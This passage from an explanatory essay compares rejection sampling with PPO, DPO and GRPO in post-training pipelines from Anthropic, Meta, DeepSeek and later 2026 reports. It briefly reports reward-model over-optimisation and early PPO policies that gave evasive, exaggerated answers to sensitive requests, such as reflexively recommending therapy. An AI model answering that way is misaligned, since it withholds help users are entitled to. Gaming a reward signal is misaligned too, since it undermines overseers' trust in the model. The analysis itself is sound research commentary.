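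PPO started from the selected checkpoint, so the two points show the same model before and after an additional stage of training. They are evidence that PPO could still improve a 70-billion-parameter model after rejection sampling, but not that PPO was the best use of the extra computation. The same 102,400 to 204,800 replies would have been enough for another best-of-16 round on 6,400 to 12,800 prompts.

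The choice of judges also limits the result. One judge was Meta's own reward model, which the team admits may favour Llama 2-Chat, and PPO trains directly on reward-model scores. The other was GPT-4, which should be more neutral. The test used 584 prompts for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points for helpfulness and 1.3 for safety. A small gap between the two versions could be due to chance.

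Human raters compared only major versions. Against ChatGPT, the finished 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of those with a winner. With GPT-4 as the judge and a different set of prompts, the latest version's win rate was above 60%. These results are for the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much PPO contributed.

The improvement from one version to the next also can't measure the effect of another round of selection, because each version had new preference data and a better reward model. After version 3, Meta began reusing the best responses from earlier rounds and, at about the same time, added Ghost Attention, which trained the model to keep following an instruction throughout a long conversation.

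*Llama 2* reports that reinforcement learning "proved highly effective", though many team members had at first preferred supervised training. This praise covers the whole method of training on human comparisons, so it can't count as support for PPO specifically. The report classes both PPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as reinforcement learning algorithms, and four of the five model versions used only rejection sampling.

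The team checked for over-optimisation by scoring its models with a second, more general reward model trained on public data and watching for divergence between the two sets of scores. It saw none, and suggested that the repeated updates of the reward model might be the reason.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds with PPO

Anthropic had tried a similar cycle a year earlier, using only PPO to update its models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), crowdworkers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at every turn. In the last phase of data collection, the team deployed new PPO-trained models roughly once a week for about five weeks.

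The project also used best-of-N sampling, but only to gather data. The table shows which models wrote the replies that the crowdworkers compared.

| Source of the replies | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| PPO-trained models | 22,000 | None |

Rejection sampling made the chat noticeably slower. The crowdworkers complained, and Anthropic raised their pay. Few companies could ask the public to accept such delays, which is one practical reason to train a model to produce the kind of responses that selection would pick.

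Bai and colleagues collected the later data to teach the reward model about good replies. They found that the model became less accurate when both replies in a pair scored highly, partly because it had seen few such pairs. Best-of-16 sampling and PPO could both supply more of them. Each week, the team added the new comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models, and trained new policies against those. Like Meta, they did not continue training the previous policy. To keep the new data varied, they deployed several snapshots at once, including some from earlier rounds.

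There were early signs that the cycle worked, but Bai and colleagues warn that some of the improvement in the data may have come from the crowdworkers, who probably became more skilled during the project.

Anthropic used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), so a drift of 100 nats lowered the reward by only 0.1 points. On this reward model's scale, a 0.1-point lead corresponds to winning about 52.5% of comparisons rather than 50%. The training data offered some protection instead, since the reward model kept learning from the latest policies.

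That protection was incomplete. To test it, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against the first model. Its scores from both models rose early on but later diverged, with the second model's score lower. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones. Small policies were harder to stabilise, possibly because nearly all the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models.

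PPO training also revealed a flaw in how the team collected its harmlessness data. Crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful replies had picked the more harmful of each pair, so the reward model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful response to a bad request. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever people expressed any displeasure. The team reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Rejection sampling with the same reward model would also have favoured evasive replies, but it could only have chosen among those the language model already wrote.

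Anthropic trained with PPO in every round, while Meta used rejection sampling for most of its rounds. Both companies collected new comparisons from the latest model, retrained the reward model on them and started each policy afresh. Neither company tested how much of its progress depended on this shared cycle and how much on the choice between PPO and rejection sampling.

### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

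Meta dropped PPO from its next generation of models. Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta used the reward model to select replies for SFT, then trained the resulting model with DPO. Meta reported that it had also tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, particularly on a test of following precise instructions. It also wanted a simple recipe because it thought reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

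This decision gives little evidence about how PPO compares with rejection sampling, because Meta kept rejection sampling where it had been in Llama 2 and used DPO for the stage after it. DPO learns from stored preference pairs, which can become outdated as the model changes, so Meta relied mainly on the newest pairs, collected from the best models of the previous rounds. Meta published no table of its PPO runs, so outsiders cannot tell how well it tuned them.

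DeepSeek used rejection sampling to build fine-tuning data for R1. Its developers first trained the base model on a small set of long worked solutions, then ran GRPO on problems with checkable answers. They sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. They trained the original base model on the combined set for two passes, then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for general requests.

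In that pipeline, rejection sampling transferred what the model had learned through reinforcement learning to a fresh copy of the base model. The filter removed responses with mixed languages and other faults that it detected, and the new examples restored skills that the first stage had neglected.

DeepSeek also compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while the one trained with SFT on the 800,000 examples from the R1 pipeline scored 72.6%. As with Llama 2's smaller models, the supervised version had a much stronger teacher, so the result supports distillation rather than selecting samples in itself.

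### Pipelines from late 2025 and 2026

In more recent reports, developers mostly replace PPO with GRPO or a variant of it, and many score replies with programs instead of reward models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its reinforcement learning data had an answer that a program could check, so its developers saw no need for a reward model whose noise might dominate the updates. They ran reinforcement learning twice, once from an SFT model that answers directly and once from one that reasons first, and released the results as separate models.

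*WEFT* (2026) adapts rejection sampling to long jobs in its recipe for models that use software tools. A teacher model works through a chain of tasks, and a program checks each one. If a task fails, the system restores the state from before that task and retries only that task, up to a fixed number of times. Once every task has passed, the successful attempts together form one training example.

Suppose a job has ten tasks and the teacher has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. Only 11% of complete attempts would succeed. Restarting the job after every failure would take an average of about 42 task attempts per successful job, while repeating only the failed task would take 12.5. The developers then use reinforcement learning for the next stage.

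*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six open models, departs from the usual order. For three of the models, including the largest with 375 billion parameters, the developers merged the output of the reinforcement learning stage into one model and then applied SFT. Two others skipped reinforcement learning and went straight to SFT. The SFT data came mainly from other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. During the phase with a constant learning rate, the developers used all of these examples without checking whether they were correct, so that phase did not use rejection sampling.

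The table lists these recipes, the earlier ones, and Olmo 3, the open model family in which Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety at each training stage.

| Pipeline | Selection | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | At answer time, to collect comparisons | None | PPO in every round |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | In all five versions | None | PPO after selection in version 5 |
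| Llama 3, 2024 | Before SFT in every round | After SFT in every round | PPO tried and dropped |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Between two reinforcement learning stages | None | GRPO before and after selection |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | No separate stage | After SFT | GRPO variant, last |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026 | None between SFT and reinforcement learning | None after SFT | GRPO variant, last |
| *WEFT*, 2026 | Builds the SFT data | None | After SFT |
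| *K2-Horizon*, 2026 | No correctness filter in the main SFT phase | None between reinforcement learning and SFT | Before SFT, in three of six models |

Some of these systems are closer to chat assistants than others. WEFT trains tool-using agents, and K2-Horizon's developers tested their models on programming and science as well as general tasks.

At least one recent system still updates its weights only through rejection sampling. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a small model and improving the program around it, which controls the model's tools and the information it sees. To train the model, they sampled eight attempts per prompt, kept the successful ones, took some gradient steps and sampled again from the updated model. They cite earlier work that describes such updates as simpler and more stable than policy-gradient methods. The full system outperformed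 weight training alone in all three test areas, but they did not compare rejection sampling with PPO or GRPO.

### Why selection often comes first

One reason for the usual order is that a weak model succeeds too rarely for reinforcement learning to begin well. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. A GRPO group of eight replies will contain no correct answer 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a group. A developer who draws 192 replies in advance has an 85% chance of finding at least one correct answer to train on. If training on such answers raises the success rate to 20%, only 17% of GRPO groups will contain no correct answer.

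Selection also helps most at the start, while the model's replies still vary widely. If their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 16 replies scores on average 1.77 points above the mean. Once training has cut the standard deviation to half a point, that gain falls to 0.88. Scores also become less varied under PPO, but it can build up a large change over hundreds of small steps, each using replies from the newest policy.

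*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) provides direct evidence that an early rejection-sampling stage can help, though in chemistry and with DPO in place of PPO. In one set of runs, models went through an initial stage, then rejection-sampling SFT, then DPO. A second set skipped the rejection sampling.

| Model | After the initial stage | DPO only | Rejection sampling, then DPO |
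|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.0% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

For the smaller model, selection accounted for about half of the total gain. The shorter pipeline had only 7% fewer preference pairs, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the difference, but it also had one less stage of training. For the larger model, the benefit was 0.8 points, with a 95% range from 0.1 to 1.5. This fits the idea that selection matters most when a model is weak, although two models are too few to confirm it.

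The same order also saves compute. A developer can reuse selected replies to train models of several sizes and later versions. A PPO run improves one particular model, and a later round that starts again from the base model loses that improvement unless new samples carry it over. It therefore makes sense to save the PPO run, which takes more compute, for a version that may be released.

Reinforcement learning also tends to come last because SFT applied after it may undo part of what the policy has just learned from its own samples. SFT on stored replies moves a model towards whatever those replies contain, including the habits of the older or different models that wrote them. K2-Horizon's developers accepted that risk, while DeepSeek's avoided much of it by using the reinforcement-learned model to write the examples and then running reinforcement learning again. As Lambert notes, rejection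 sampling can follow instruction tuning, preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so the method itself doesn't require a particular place in the pipeline.

### Why adoption is weak evidence

A method that appears in many successful models has been tested in wide use, which most research papers don't offer. In Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert complains that the debate over DPO and PPO produced many papers with implausible benchmark scores and no released model that people kept using. He singles out claims that 7-billion-parameter models had beaten GPT-4. A company that ships a model to millions of people would soon find out if its training had failed so obviously.

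A model that works well shows that its training recipe is good enough, though, not that each part of the recipe is better than the alternatives. The developers in these reports rarely trained the same model with both methods. A final stage that raises the score also adds computation, and often uses newer data and a better reward model, so another round of the earlier method might have raised the score as much.

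Developers also choose methods for reasons unrelated to the quality of the result. Many of Llama 2's researchers came from a field where reinforcement learning seemed unstable and obscure, and rejection sampling let them reuse their supervised training code. These factors may have influenced the order of their training stages as much as any measurement did. Meta's decisions could also support opposite conclusions about PPO, since it added PPO to its pipeline in 2023 and left it out in 2024. Its stated reasons for the change included compute and simplicity, which matter more for a model of 405 billion parameters than for one of 7 billion.

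Published recipes are not a fair sample either, because companies that keep their methods secret may use different ones. In Interconnects' 2024 *RLHF roundup*, Lambert writes that off-the-record conversations had led him to believe PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". He cautions that nobody mentions which tests went into the average.
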